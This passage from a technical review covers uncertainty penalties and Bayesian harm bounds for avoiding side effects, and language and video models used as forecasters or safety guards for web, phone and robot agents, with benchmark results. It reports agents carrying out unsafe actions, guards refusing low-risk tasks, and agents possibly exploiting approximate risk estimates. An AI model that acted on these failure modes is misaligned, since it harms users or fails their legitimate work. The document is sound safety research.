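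Ten samples are too few to detect a rare harm reliably. If 5% of the predicted outcomes end in a fall, there is a 60% chance that ten samples include none. Akgül and colleagues replace sampling with a direct calculation of how uncertainty passes through the value network, which made training converge faster. Their method treats the output of every layer as normally distributed. This approximation probably suits values that vary smoothly better than an either-or outcome, such as whether a rack falls or stands.

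A complete objective needs both kinds of doubt. Suppose the real goal is to maximize the discounted sum of r − λI. The agent can then train on

r̃ = r − λ(Î + u_I) − βu

and MOPO's three-step proof gives

J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2λ · ε_I(π) − 2β · ε(π)

where J now includes the impact penalty and ε_I is the discounted sum of u_I. The term u_I allows for a wrong forecast of the impact. The term βu allows for the plan continuing from a different state than the model predicted, which could change every later reward and penalty.

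The two terms can count the same uncertainty twice. If the models disagree about whether a push topples the rack, that disagreement increases u_I, and it also increases u if u covers the whole state. Counting it in u is justified only if a fallen rack would affect what happens later, for example by blocking the robot's route. With the stepwise baseline, a rack on the floor adds nothing to later impact penalties, because it is on the floor in the baseline too. Basing u on uncertainty about later return, as MOBILE does, avoids most of this double counting.

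Ordinary randomness raises a similar problem. A well-understood action with a 10% chance of an impact of 10 has an average impact of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. Adding one standard deviation raises the penalty from 1 to 4, even though more data would not change the forecast. A designer may want the agent to avoid such gambles, but that is a separate decision from how to treat missing data.

### Comparing rules on the warehouse example

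Suppose five models forecast the impact of the robot's two main options, and λ is 1.

| Action | Reward | Forecast impacts | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the crate around | 3 | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.06 |
| Push the rack | 5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 6.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

Four models predict that the push is nearly harmless, and one predicts that the rack falls. The next table shows the reward minus the penalty under five rules.

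| Rule | Carry | Push | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average forecast | 2.0 | 3.4 | Push |
| Average plus one standard deviation | 1.9 | 1.2 | Carry |
| Highest forecast from any model | 1.9 | −1.0 | Carry |
| Average, with a ban if the standard deviation exceeds 1 | 2.0 | Banned | Carry |
| Average, with a ban if the chance of an impact above 3 exceeds 10% | 2.0 | Banned | Carry |

*The average forecast* is the right rule if each model is equally likely to be correct. Pushing then scores about 4.5 four times out of five and −1.0 the other time, which is better on average than a steady 2.0. But if one model in five forecasts a fall, the chance of a fall isn't necessarily 20%, because the models may share mistakes.

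*Adding a multiple k of the standard deviation* makes the robot carry the crate once k exceeds 0.65. The result also depends on the size of the ensemble. If 99 models forecast 0.5 and one forecasts 6.0, the average plus one standard deviation is only 1.1, and the robot goes back to pushing it.

*The highest forecast* still reflects a large side effect that only one model predicts, but it becomes more pessimistic as the ensemble grows. If the forecasts are normally distributed, the highest of 5 is on average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 100 is 2.5 above it.

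Judging plans by the worst plausible model can also discourage side effects without any impact measure. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) proves that, with high probability, such an agent gains nothing by causing an event that has never happened before. For example, if no rack has ever fallen, the agent has no reason to make one fall. The result covers events up to a chosen level of complexity and requires that the agent gave the true model some weight at the start. The agent can still improve on the mentor it learns from. In one example, the mentor picks heads and tails equally often, and the agent learns to pick heads because heads gives more reward.

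A hard cut-off applies regardless of the size of the reward. Yu and colleagues prefer a gradual penalty because it lets the agent take a few risky steps and then return to familiar situations. This advantage matters less when side effects are irreversible, since one risky step can bring down a rack.

### A bound on the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, give a more careful way to decide which models to consider. They compare the problem to a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is true. A majority vote can miss a danger if the member with the true theory is in the minority. Using the most alarming theory avoids this, but only plausible theories should count.

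Their method gives each theory a posterior weight, its probability given the data, and ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps each theory whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound on the probability of harm is the highest probability of harm under any remaining theory.

Let P* be the weight that the true theory had before any data. If α is below δP*, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the bound for any action. This holds even if the data are not independent samples, which matters for an agent whose choices affect what it observes.

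With five equally likely models, one of which is true, P* is 0.2, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.01. The model that forecasts a fall has a weight of 0.2, so the method keeps it, and the bound on the probability of harm from pushing is 100%. If later data reduced that model's weight below α, the method would drop it and could allow the push.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method in a simulated game with ten options. Each option's average reward depended on a hidden list of ten zeros and ones, and a reward above a set threshold caused an explosion that ended the game. With α close to zero, the safeguard rejected almost everything, so the agent seldom died but earned little. With α close to 1, the agent died often. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging the harm probability over all the theories. There were 1,024 possible lists, so a 95% guarantee would need an α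 below about 0.00005, where the agent does very little.

Even a safeguard given the true theory often failed when it allowed a 10% chance of harm per step. If each of 25 steps carries that risk, the chance of at least one explosion is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or 93%. A warehouse robot that takes a 0.1% risk in each of 1,000 decisions has a 63% chance of causing harm at least once. The limit on risk should therefore apply to the whole period of use.

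Calculating the method's weights for realistic theories also takes a great deal of computation, and Bengio and colleagues say an agent might learn to find loopholes in an approximate risk estimate. *World Models* (2026) describes another approach, in which a Bayesian world model supplies error bounds and the agent maximizes return while keeping the probability of a safety violation within a limit, but it depends on the accuracy of those bounds.

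### When every model misses the harm

Now suppose the robot can also cut the strap. The reward is 4, all five models forecast an impact of 0.2, and the true impact is 8 because the stack falls. Cutting the strap scores 3.8 under every rule in the table, more than carrying or pushing, but its true score is −4. The standard deviation of the forecasts is zero, so neither cut-off applies. Bengio and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply either, because the true theory is not among the five.

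A stronger uncertainty penalty makes the strap look better by comparison, because it lowers the other actions' scores and leaves the strap's unchanged. *Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Brandfonbrener, Tachet des Combes and Laroche, 2022) describes this weakness in general. As the weight on uncertainty increases, the agent comes to ignore reward and seeks the lowest estimated uncertainty, exploiting any estimate that is wrongly low. Reducing the weight makes the agent pursue predicted reward instead, so no setting solves the problem.

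Their alternative limits how far the agent may depart from the logged behavior:

Σₐ u(s, a) · |π(a | s) − π_log(a | s)| ≤ ε

When ε is zero, the agent copies the logged behavior, however poor the uncertainty estimates are. The method calculates u(s, a) by dividing the uncertainty about the state by the square root of the action's logged probability. An action that never appears in the log therefore has infinite uncertainty, even if all the models predict the same result. In tests on simple control tasks and Atari games, the method consistently outperformed a pessimistic penalty that used the same uncertainty estimates.

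This would stop the robot from cutting the strap if "cut" is a separate action that never appears in the logs. Like MOReL's detector, it could still miss the harm if the robot can snap the strap just by driving forward.

### The case against pessimism

Ni and colleagues argue that pessimism throws away useful options. A pessimistic agent prepares for the worst model m that fits the data, while a Bayesian agent maximizes its average return over all of them:

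Pessimistic: maximize over π the minimum over m of J(π, m)

Bayesian: maximize over π the average over m of J(π, m)

The NEUBAY agent follows the Bayesian approach and remembers what has happened since the start of the run. It can try something uncertain, observe the result and change its behavior.

An example with two slot-machine arms illustrates the benefit. The data cover only one arm, which pays out half the time. The uncertainty of an ensemble trained on these data was about ten times as high for the other arm. With a large enough penalty, the agent always chose the familiar arm. The agent with no penalty briefly tried the unfamiliar arm and then settled on the better one. It did slightly worse than the penalized agent when the unfamiliar arm was worse, and much better when that arm was better.

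For example, suppose the agent has 100 pulls and spends 10 testing the unfamiliar arm. If that arm pays 10% of the time, the agent loses 4 payouts on average by testing it. If it pays 90% of the time, the agent gains 40.

The results on standard benchmarks were more mixed. The table compares NEUBAY's average scores with those of the best competing method, or the best competing model-based method in the last two rows.

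| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit (robotic hand tasks) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze (four-legged maze tasks) | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY had the best average score on 7 of the 33 datasets, and 3 of those gains were statistically significant. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage.

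Ni and colleagues then added an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY without changing anything else. The last two rows leave out tasks on which NEUBAY scored zero.

| Benchmark | No penalty | Weight 0.04 | Weight 0.2 | Weight 1 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Adroit | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
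| AntMaze | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

These results are strong evidence that a large penalty on all uncertainty can hurt performance. But some tasks benefited from a penalty. On Hopper's medium dataset, it raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The best penalty weight varied by task. NEUBAY is also still somewhat cautious, because it uses disagreement between models to cut simulated runs short.

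The slot machine argument assumes that trying the unfamiliar arm risks little. Suppose the first pull of that arm might end the game. If every payout rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, learning which arm is better raises the average payout rate from 50% to at most 62.5%. Over 100 pulls, the trial is worth making only if the chance of ending the game is below 20%. Pushing the rack would show which of the warehouse robot's models was right, but the push itself could knock the rack over.

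A Bayesian agent could take irreversible harm into account if its reward included the harm and its models gave it a realistic probability. But the reward usually leaves out side effects, and in the strap example the models don't give the harm a realistic probability. Ni and colleagues recommend bringing back uncertainty penalties where safety is critical. For side effects, it makes sense to penalize uncertainty about serious, irreversible harm much more than uncertainty about how well an action will perform the task.

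### The survival instinct

Pessimism can also make an agent safer when its reward is wrong. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained agents on rewards that were all zero, random, or the negative of the true reward. Some agents still performed well, and a few did better than agents trained on the true reward. In the hopper task, agents trained on the wrong rewards also stayed upright longer than the policies that produced the data.

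Li and colleagues explain this by showing that a sufficiently pessimistic agent behaves as if it were constrained to stay within the data over the long term. They call this tendency a *survival instinct* and prove that several algorithms have it, including the theoretical versions of MOPO and MOReL. Hopper runs end when the body falls, so the longest runs in the data are also the good ones. An agent that tries to stay in familiar situations therefore learns not to fall.

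If the data contain only safe states, and some safe policy stays within them, then with high probability the agent will visit only safe states. Li and colleagues tested this on a safety benchmark by deleting every transition that had a safety cost and running two ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. These performed about as well as the best specialized methods, and safety costs were generally low except on one group of tasks. The agent needed neither an impact measure nor a safety term in its reward, which makes the result attractive for work on side effects.

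The effect depends heavily on the data. All the HalfCheetah runs last 1,000 steps, so staying within the data doesn't favor good behavior. On this data, agents trained on wrong rewards usually did no better than imitation. The effect was also weaker on data from many policies, because such data offers more ways to stay in familiar situations. If robots in the warehouse logs regularly scraped racks, a pessimistic agent may treat scraping as normal.

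Training the world model on records of accidents, such as falling racks, helps it forecast them but also makes them familiar. A designer can still train the model on those records but leave them out when defining the states the agent may visit.

### Setting the weights

The impact weight λ sets how much reward to give up to avoid one unit of impact, which is a value judgment. The multiplier k on the standard deviation sets how much to distrust the forecasts, which testers can measure.

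The withheld-action test gives a way to set k. For each trial, testers calculate

(true impact − average forecast) / standard deviation of the forecasts

and set k at the 95th percentile of the results. If the errors are normal and the standard deviation is accurate, k is 1.64. Whatever the shape of the distribution, 4.36 is enough if its mean and standard deviation are accurate. Ensembles often understate their errors, so the measured value may be much higher. It applies only to actions similar to those in the test, and it does nothing for the strap, where the standard deviation is zero.

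The next table shows what the robot does at different values of λ if it can carry, push or do nothing. Doing nothing has no reward and no impact.

| k | Pushes the rack | Carries the crate around | Does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | λ below 3.1 | Never | λ above 3.1 |
| 1 | λ below 0.73 | λ from 0.73 to 2.8 | λ above 2.8 |
| 4.36 | λ below 0.20 | λ from 0.20 to 2.4 | λ above 2.4 |

If the penalty uses only the average forecast, no value of λ makes the robot carry the crate. As λ falls, the robot goes straight from doing nothing to pushing the rack, the kind of jump that Lindner and colleagues warn about. Including the forecast's spread creates a range of λ values at which the robot does its job safely. But if the robot can also cut the strap, then with k = 1 it cuts the strap at every λ from 0.28 to 20 and does nothing at higher values.

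A high λ can't correct a poor impact measure either. In the example, carrying the crate has an impact of 1.0 and a harmless push only 0.5. If the robot had to deliver the crate and minimized only average impact, it would still push whenever the chance of a fall was below 9%. To prevent this, the designer would have to give a fall a much higher impact than 6, or include it in a separate limit on the probability of harm.

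In published experiments, researchers have mostly chosen weights by trial. Krakovna and colleagues tried a range of values for each penalty and environment, and kept the one with the best average performance over the last 100 episodes. Yu and colleagues chose MOPO's weights by the final performance of the trained policy. In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) criticize the common practice of running many unreported trials in the real environment to tune methods that are supposed to work without such trials.

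A simulator can replace some real trials. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* varied the weight of a MOPO-style penalty on a simulated four-legged robot. A higher weight brought the predicted reward closer to the reward in the simulator but also lowered the predicted reward. A designer can raise the weight until the two rewards are acceptably close, then check that the robot still completes its task.

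Average reward is a poor basis for choosing the final policy. Jackson and colleagues found that some policies had a lower average score than others but a higher best score, and these policies sometimes looked better in a short series of trials. Rare harms are even easier to miss in so few trials.

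## Using a pretrained language or video model as the forecaster

Most of the forecasters described so far learned only from records of the task at hand. A *pretrained model* is a large network trained on a broad collection of text, images or video before anyone adapts it to a particular job. That collection includes other people's attempts, so it may cover actions the agent has never tried. For example, the warehouse robot has never pushed a rack, but public videos show racks tipping over, and safety manuals explain why people strap tall loads.

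The robot's logs can't show whether the racks are bolted down, but a model trained on data from many warehouses may have learned that a rack in the middle of an aisle is probably loose. A pretrained model also takes an image or a page of text as input instead of a fixed list of variables, so it can respond to a strap that no designer thought to list.

The disadvantage of a pretrained model is that nobody can easily check what its knowledge covers. A designer can count the logged transitions near each step of a plan, but can't count the relevant examples in a huge training set that the developer may never have published. Training ten copies to see where they disagree would also cost about ten times as much as training one, so designers usually need other ways to spot doubtful forecasts.

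### Asking a language model what a click will do

*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024) introduced WebDreamer, an early system of this kind. Before a web agent acts, WebDreamer has a language model simulate the pages that might follow and score them. The paper also presents a smaller model trained for this task on more than 3.1 million synthetic interactions. WebDreamer was designed to complete tasks with fewer real clicks, but later systems apply the same method to safety.

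Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SafePred*, give a detailed version for agents that operate a computer:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as a click or a command.
2. A language model receives the proposed action, a text description of the screen, the user's task, a list of safety rules, the last few steps and the agent's current plan.
3. The model describes the immediate result, such as which parts of the screen will change.
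4. It also describes the longer-term result, including whether the action will create an obstacle and whether anyone could undo it.
5. It lists the safety rules that these results would break and explains why. A fixed formula turns the list into a risk score.
6. If the score is low enough, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise it receives the forecast and proposes something else.

For example, an agent setting up a Python project may change the system-wide version of Python. The project then runs, but other programs that relied on the old version stop working, and the user may have to reinstall the operating system. Only the fourth step would reveal this harm.

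Chen and colleagues have the model predict the longer-term result directly, because they consider step-by-step simulation unreliable on changing screens. This avoids the compounding error of a long rollout, but it leaves no intermediate predictions to check.

An agent's fallback when no proposal passes matters as much as the forecast. In *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026), a second model judges each simulated result and outputs a confidence level. The agent revises its proposals until one passes. If it reaches a limit first, it carries out the action with the highest confidence so far. That rule may suit a product search, but it would let an agent delete a file just because its other proposals had lower confidence.

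*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes ToolEmu, which replaces an agent's real tools with a language model that imitates them, so testers can find risky actions without causing damage.

### How often language models foresee harm

For *WebGuard*, Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025) collected 4,939 actions from 193 real websites. Trained annotators labeled each one safe, low-risk or high-risk. High-risk actions, such as sending an email or deleting an account, have significant or irreversible consequences. The annotators carried out an action only when they couldn't otherwise decide on its label.

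The table shows the share of high-risk actions that each model failed to label as high-risk. The first three models were given no training examples from the dataset. They received each page either as text or as a screenshot, and the table shows the result for whichever format led to fewer misses. Zheng and colleagues trained the last model, a small one, on part of the dataset.

| Model | Little-visited sites | New kinds of site | New sites of a familiar kind | Sites used in training |
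|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 69% | 61% | 49% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 59% | 46% | 58% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 34% | 21% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained on the dataset | 14% | 33% | 10% | 17% |

GPT-4o-mini missed fewer high-risk actions than the larger models, but probably because it flagged actions as high-risk too readily. In the format that produced its 22% figure, it correctly labeled only 6.5% of the low-risk actions. A typical false alarm was a "Checkout" button that only opened the next page of an order. The trained model did much better, but it outputs a label without a forecast, so its success doesn't show that forecasting helps.

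These models were from 2024 and early 2025. *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (Hu, Cristea and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on simulated and recorded web pages. Each model received a written policy stating what the agent may do, and had to predict the result of an action, report the evidence relevant to safety, and decide whether to carry out the action, ask the user or refuse. The table covers 240 unsafe and 60 safe cases, and its middle column is calculated from the published averages.

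| Model | Unsafe actions it would have carried out | Safe actions it would have held back | Decisive evidence it reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 11% | 0% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13% | 5% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 2% | 31% |

The miss rates are far lower than in WebGuard, but the two tests differ too much for the comparison to measure progress. This test supplied a written policy, which makes the decision easier, and its pages were not live websites. The settings also varied between the three models, so small differences in the table mean little.

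The last column shows that a plausible forecast can omit decisive evidence. In a separate check of ten open models, people judged 86.1% of 3,000 predictions plausible, but the predictions included only 23% to 38% of the decisive evidence. One forecast correctly stated that a software update would install but omitted that the update came from an unverified source. The warehouse equivalent is a forecast that the robot will drive through the gap, with no mention of the strap. Unlike a missing state variable, the omitted fact was in the model's input, but the effect on the decision is the same.

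A model can also forecast an action's effects well and still misjudge whether the action is safe. Wang and colleagues treat forecasting and judging safety as separate stages at which a model can fail. *SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests a guard for phone agents that describes the next screen in words and labels the action safe or unsafe. The guard's model correctly answered 76.2% of yes-or-no questions about the next screen, compared with 83.2% for people and 72.7% for GPT-5.1. Another model, trained only to predict screens, predicted them slightly better than the model it started from (71.4% against 70.2%) but missed 49% of unsafe tasks, compared with 36% for the starting model.

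SeerGuard's own model missed 21 of 102 unsafe tasks and raised false alarms on about 41 of 102 safe ones. In that test, the model was given the whole course of each task, including what happened after the unsafe step, so the result measures recognition more than foresight. In live tests, SeerGuard had to decide before each action. The published scores imply that adding it to an agent based on Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the share of high-risk tasks the agent completed from 46% to 16% and raised the share of low-risk tasks it refused from 0 to 26%.

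There is less evidence on delayed harm. SafePred raised compliance with safety rules from 87% to 99% across 100 computer tasks. But on the subset with long-term risks, the unguarded agent complied 93.2% of the time, apparently on 41 of 44 tasks, so the improvement there comes from about three tasks. A general safety warning in the prompt also achieved full compliance on this subset, though the agent then completed only one of the tasks. When Chen and colleagues had guards label single steps in a set of web tasks, SafePred was right 90.6% of the time with 4.5% false alarms, compared with 89.5% accuracy for the best guard without a forecast.

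False alarms have drawbacks even when the rule behind them is sensible. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) blocked every tool call for which a hand-written list gave no good way to undo the result. Across six agents and three kinds of customer service, the block raised the average task score in 8 of 18 combinations. In airline bookings, it helped weaker agents but lowered the scores of the two strongest. Kang and colleagues warn that the score doesn't measure how much harm the block prevented.

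### Video models as simulators for robot safety

A video model can forecast what a robot's cameras will see. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team fine-tuned Veo 2, a general video generator, on robot recordings. The model takes the current images from four cameras and a sequence of planned robot poses, then generates the video that should follow. The robot's policy chooses its next movements based on the generated images, so the model can simulate a complete attempt.

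The team compared these generated attempts with more than 1,600 real trials of a two-armed robot. Eight versions of the policy attempted five kinds of task, such as putting grapes in a box, and people judged whether each generated attempt succeeded. The model ranked the policies accurately but predicted lower success rates than the robot achieved.

The team then changed the scenes with an image editor and built matching real scenes. For the best policy, the model correctly predicted that nearby toys would affect its success rate least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates across these changes was 0.86. This is strong evidence that a pretrained video model can compare policies in scenes that the robot's recordings don't contain.

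For the safety tests, another model helped generate scenes in which the danger depended on how the robot moved. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it shut the lid with scissors still on the keyboard. The team rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same way.

The safety tests show that the simulator can expose dangerous behavior before anyone is at risk, but the paper reports confirmed examples without a miss rate or a false-alarm rate. The examples also depend mainly on predicting where the policy will move the arm. The video didn't have to show whether the laptop's screen would crack, which is harder to predict.

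Contact between objects remained a weak point. In one generated video, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. Hansen and Wang use *hallucination* for output that looks plausible but no longer matches reality. They note that it can start when the model encodes the image, predicts the next state or draws the result, and that later stages amplify early mistakes.

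A single falsely predicted collision can change which action scores higher. In the earlier warehouse example, carrying the crate around scores 2, and a push that topples the rack scores −1. Suppose the video model correctly predicts that the push will topple the rack, but falsely predicts that the crate will hit another rack during the detour. If that collision adds 6 to the detour's predicted impact, carrying scores −4 and the robot chooses the push.

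Something also has to identify harm in the predicted video, because a video contains no variable for "rack has fallen". *World Action Planner* uses a second model, which interprets images and text, for this. For example, if the predicted video shows the gripper about to hit the rim of a basket, this model raises the gripper's path. The paper's bound on the loss from a poor choice adds the two models' errors together, and considering more candidate actions reduces neither model's errors.

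Forecasts may also be least reliable in unfamiliar scenes, where they are most needed. *GreenWAM* (2026) shows two failures of a robot policy that predicts video along with its actions. In a familiar scene, the predicted video correctly showed the robot leaving some blocks in the wrong order. In a scene with new clutter and lighting, the predicted video did not match what happened. These are single examples, so they don't show how often forecasts fail in either setting.

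### Rarely seen actions in the "Plausible Videos" study

*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of rare actions. The experiments varied how often the training videos departed from a default action, such as the usual kick in the usual wind, using rates of 25%, 5% and 0.5%. The test scenes needed the rarer actions. The tasks were kicking a ball in a gust, moving a block with a robot arm, and pushing blocks across a table in simulation and on real video. Most experiments used a small video model with 28 million parameters.

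Kim and colleagues score each choice by its *regret*, the amount by which it falls short of the best available action. A regret of 0 means the best action and 1 means no better than choosing at random. To decide when to trust a choice, they compare the plan with each alternative action b:

certificate = û(plan) − û(b) − ε · ‖α_b − α_plan‖

Here û is the predicted usefulness of an action and ε is the model's error on held-out videos. The weight α is the probability that a planner takes an action divided by the probability that the action appears in the data for that scene. If a planner always takes an action that occurs in a quarter of the clips, the weight is 4. If the action occurs in one clip out of 200, the weight is 200, and the last term makes the required predicted advantage much larger.

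In the simulated table task, 22% of the choices passed this test. Their average regret was 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. The 22% of choices with the sharpest videos had an average regret of 0.49, worse than the 0.26 for the rest.

Kim and colleagues tried three remedies. *Reweighting* gives rare combinations of scene and action more weight in training. *More rollouts* averages several generated videos for each action and considers more actions. *Collecting new clips* carries out the actions missing from the data and adds the results. The table shows regret averaged over four tasks. The last two rows show cautious rules that used the same data as the combined method, including its new clips.

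| Method | 0.5% departures | 5% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Reweighting only | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| More rollouts only | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| New clips only | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| All three, guided by the certificate | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Score each action by its worst rollout | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Cautious estimate from ten models | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

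The best remedy depended on how rare the actions were. In the simulated table task with 5% departures, the two stages of reweighting cut regret from 0.25 to 0.14, and considering 128 actions instead of 16 roughly halved the reweighted model's regret. With 0.5% departures, neither change helped, but adding 300 clips of the missing actions cut regret from 0.73 to 0.29, compared with 0.38 for 300 more clips of the usual behavior. Reweighting sometimes made results worse, as it did for the block-moving arm when departures were more common.

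For side effects, new clips of the action are the strongest remedy but also the least available, because recording the robot pushing a loaded rack requires carrying out the push. The measured regret also covers only task success.

### Signals of doubt

*Repeated samples* are the easiest signal to get. A designer runs the same model several times on the same action and looks at the spread of results. The spread reveals randomness in the forecasts but not a mistake that every sample repeats. In the table task with 0.5% departures, the reweighted model's regret stayed above 0.68 even with 16 rollouts per action.

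Scoring each action by its worst rollout gave 0.46, slightly worse than the standard planner's 0.44 with the same new clips. Invented contacts may be part of the reason. In the earlier example, if one of ten videos of the detour contains a false collision, averaging adds 0.6 to the forecast impact, while the worst-case rule adds 6.

*Stated confidence* has less evidence behind it. The web agent that falls back on its most confident proposal uses confidence to rank its proposals, which doesn't require accurate probabilities. Hu and colleagues studied a related signal, the probabilities that two models assigned to "carry out", "ask" and "refuse". One model almost never chose to ask, but its probabilities still separated most cases that called for a question from those that called for a refusal. Adjusting the rule for choosing an answer from these probabilities raised the average accuracy over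 the three answers by 28.9 percentage points for that model and 7.4 for the other.

The improvement didn't extend to fine distinctions. Hu and colleagues built 30 sets of three closely matched cases that called for different answers. Even with both models' adjusted probabilities combined, the system got all three cases right in only 9% of the sets. A designer could therefore use adjusted confidence to sort obvious cases, but not to decide whether the user has permitted a particular deletion.

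*Agreement between different models* helped modestly. Combining the two models added only 1.25 points beyond the better one after adjustment. In the "Plausible Videos" study, the cautious estimate, which required ten models, was the best of the pessimistic rules at every level of departures. Those ten models learned from the same clips. Models from different developers may differ more, but they probably share much of their web data and therefore miss some of the same things.

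Some researchers train a separate detector instead. *HaWMPO* (2026) generates videos for recorded actions, compares them with the real recordings, and trains a model to predict how unreliable each short stretch of video is. The detector learns only from recorded actions, so its score for an untried action is an extrapolation. *MEND* (2026) scores each predicted step without human labels and can mark the suspicious part of the image. This may catch an object that appears from nowhere, but it may miss a rack that wrongly stays upright, because that looks normal.

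Measuring coverage directly worked better than relying on the model's uncertainty. When Kim and colleagues collected clips where the model was most uncertain, regret fell only to 0.38, the same as with more clips of the usual behavior. When they chose clips to fill gaps in the data, it fell below 0.3. But their coverage measure requires access to the training data, and a designer using a pretrained model usually has only the data used to adapt it. The measure would then treat an action as uncovered if it was common in the original data but absent from the adaptation data. This error is on the safe side, but it loses the main advantage of pretraining.

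### Which lessons carry over from small control tasks

Forecasts from web and video models can also look accurate without leading to good decisions. Covering states and actions together is still important. When Kim and colleagues repeated their test with CogVideoX-2B, a pretrained video generator, certified choices had a regret of 0.016, against 0.245 for the rest. Training on the differences between actions also still helps. *Learning What Actions Change* reports that its version raised planning success on a two-armed robot by an average of 8.4 percentage points.

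There is only indirect evidence here that a wider search tends to find errors that make actions look better than they are. With 0.5% departures, considering more than 16 actions brought no improvement and slightly raised the standard model's regret, from 0.75 to 0.77. This fits the earlier results, but the change is too small to confirm them.

Nobody has tested the full impact penalty with these forecasters. SafePred and SeerGuard forecast what an action will do and compare the result with safety rules, but they don't forecast what would happen if the agent did nothing. They might therefore give the same warning for closing an account that would have expired the next day as for closing one in daily use. Nobody has tested the multiplier on the spread of forecasts either. MOReL's guarantee has no obvious counterpart here, because nobody can bound a pretrained model's error on every action it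 treats as known.

The withheld-action test is also harder to run, because testers can't remove every video of a falling rack from data the developer has already used. WebGuard's little-visited sites are a partial substitute, since a model has probably seen less of them. On those sites, o3 missed 69% of high-risk actions, a larger share than on any other group of sites. A custom-built program or an unusual piece of equipment would make a cleaner test.

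Irreversible actions are the largest gap. The Veo simulator's attempts last eight seconds, too short to show a stack toppling a minute after a push. *PrecogUI* (2026), which presents an agent that simulates screens before acting, leaves purchases and messages out of its autonomous tests because they would have real consequences, and recommends that users confirm such actions.

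## What to do when the forecast is not good enough

An agent's forecasts are often least reliable when it starts work somewhere new. Schimpf and Fluri, in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, point out that relative reachability, AUP and future tasks all need a warm-up period to learn their values, and that an agent may do harm during this period if it warms up in the real world. A designer therefore has to decide in advance what the agent will do when a forecast is unreliable. The table lists six options, roughly from least to most demanding.

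| Option | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Take a covered action | An action that the data cover for every serious harm | No such action exists, or it is too slow |
| Do nothing | A safe way to stop | Harm already under way continues |
| Ask a person | Someone who knows the answer, and an agent that recognizes when to ask | The agent doesn't ask, or the person is wrong |
| Show a person the imagined outcome | A model that can produce a clear and accurate picture | The picture leaves out the harm |
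| Run a small, reversible trial | A smaller version of the action, with effects that someone can undo | The harm appears only at full scale, or later |
| Collect data elsewhere and retrain | A test site, simulator or other robots' records with the same physics | The new data differ from the warehouse in a way that matters |

### Familiar actions and doing nothing

The warehouse robot can use the first option, because its logs cover carrying the crate down another aisle. In *How Sure to Be Safe?*, Burden, Hernandez-Orallo and Heigeartaigh (2022) show how an agent can fall back automatically. They added a confidence measure to existing agents and had a safety policy take over whenever confidence fell below a threshold. They tested two such measures in SafeLife and in Vase World, another benchmark for side effects. The size of the side effects depended on how difficult the task was. With the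 switch, the agents could reach better combinations of performance and safety than without it.

The threshold is hard to set, however. A commenter on Schimpf and Fluri's post points out that an agent's confidence in an action depends on how many options it has. An agent that divides its choice evenly between two good routes gives each a probability of 50%, but with ten good routes, each gets 10%. A threshold of 30% would trigger the safety policy only in the second case, even if both were equally safe. Switching at a fixed threshold can also make an agent too cautious. In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues propose varying the agent's caution with the uncertainty of the network that predicts safety costs.

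If no familiar action is suitable, the robot can stop, though stopping suddenly mid-turn may throw the crate off the forks, and a robot holding up a leaning rack should not let go. Schimpf and Fluri argue more generally that a method for avoiding side effects must sometimes allow an agent to have a large impact.

An impact penalty measured against inaction won't show that stopping is dangerous, as in the earlier example of the winding road. The designer has to check separately that the robot can stop safely in each kind of situation, and give it a tested way to stop, such as lowering the crate first.

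### What an answer is worth

Asking takes somebody's time, so the robot needs a way to decide when a question is worthwhile. In the earlier rack example, pushing the rack scores 4.5 on average if one of the four low forecasts is right and −1.0 if the one high forecast is right. Carrying the crate around the rack scores 2.0 either way.

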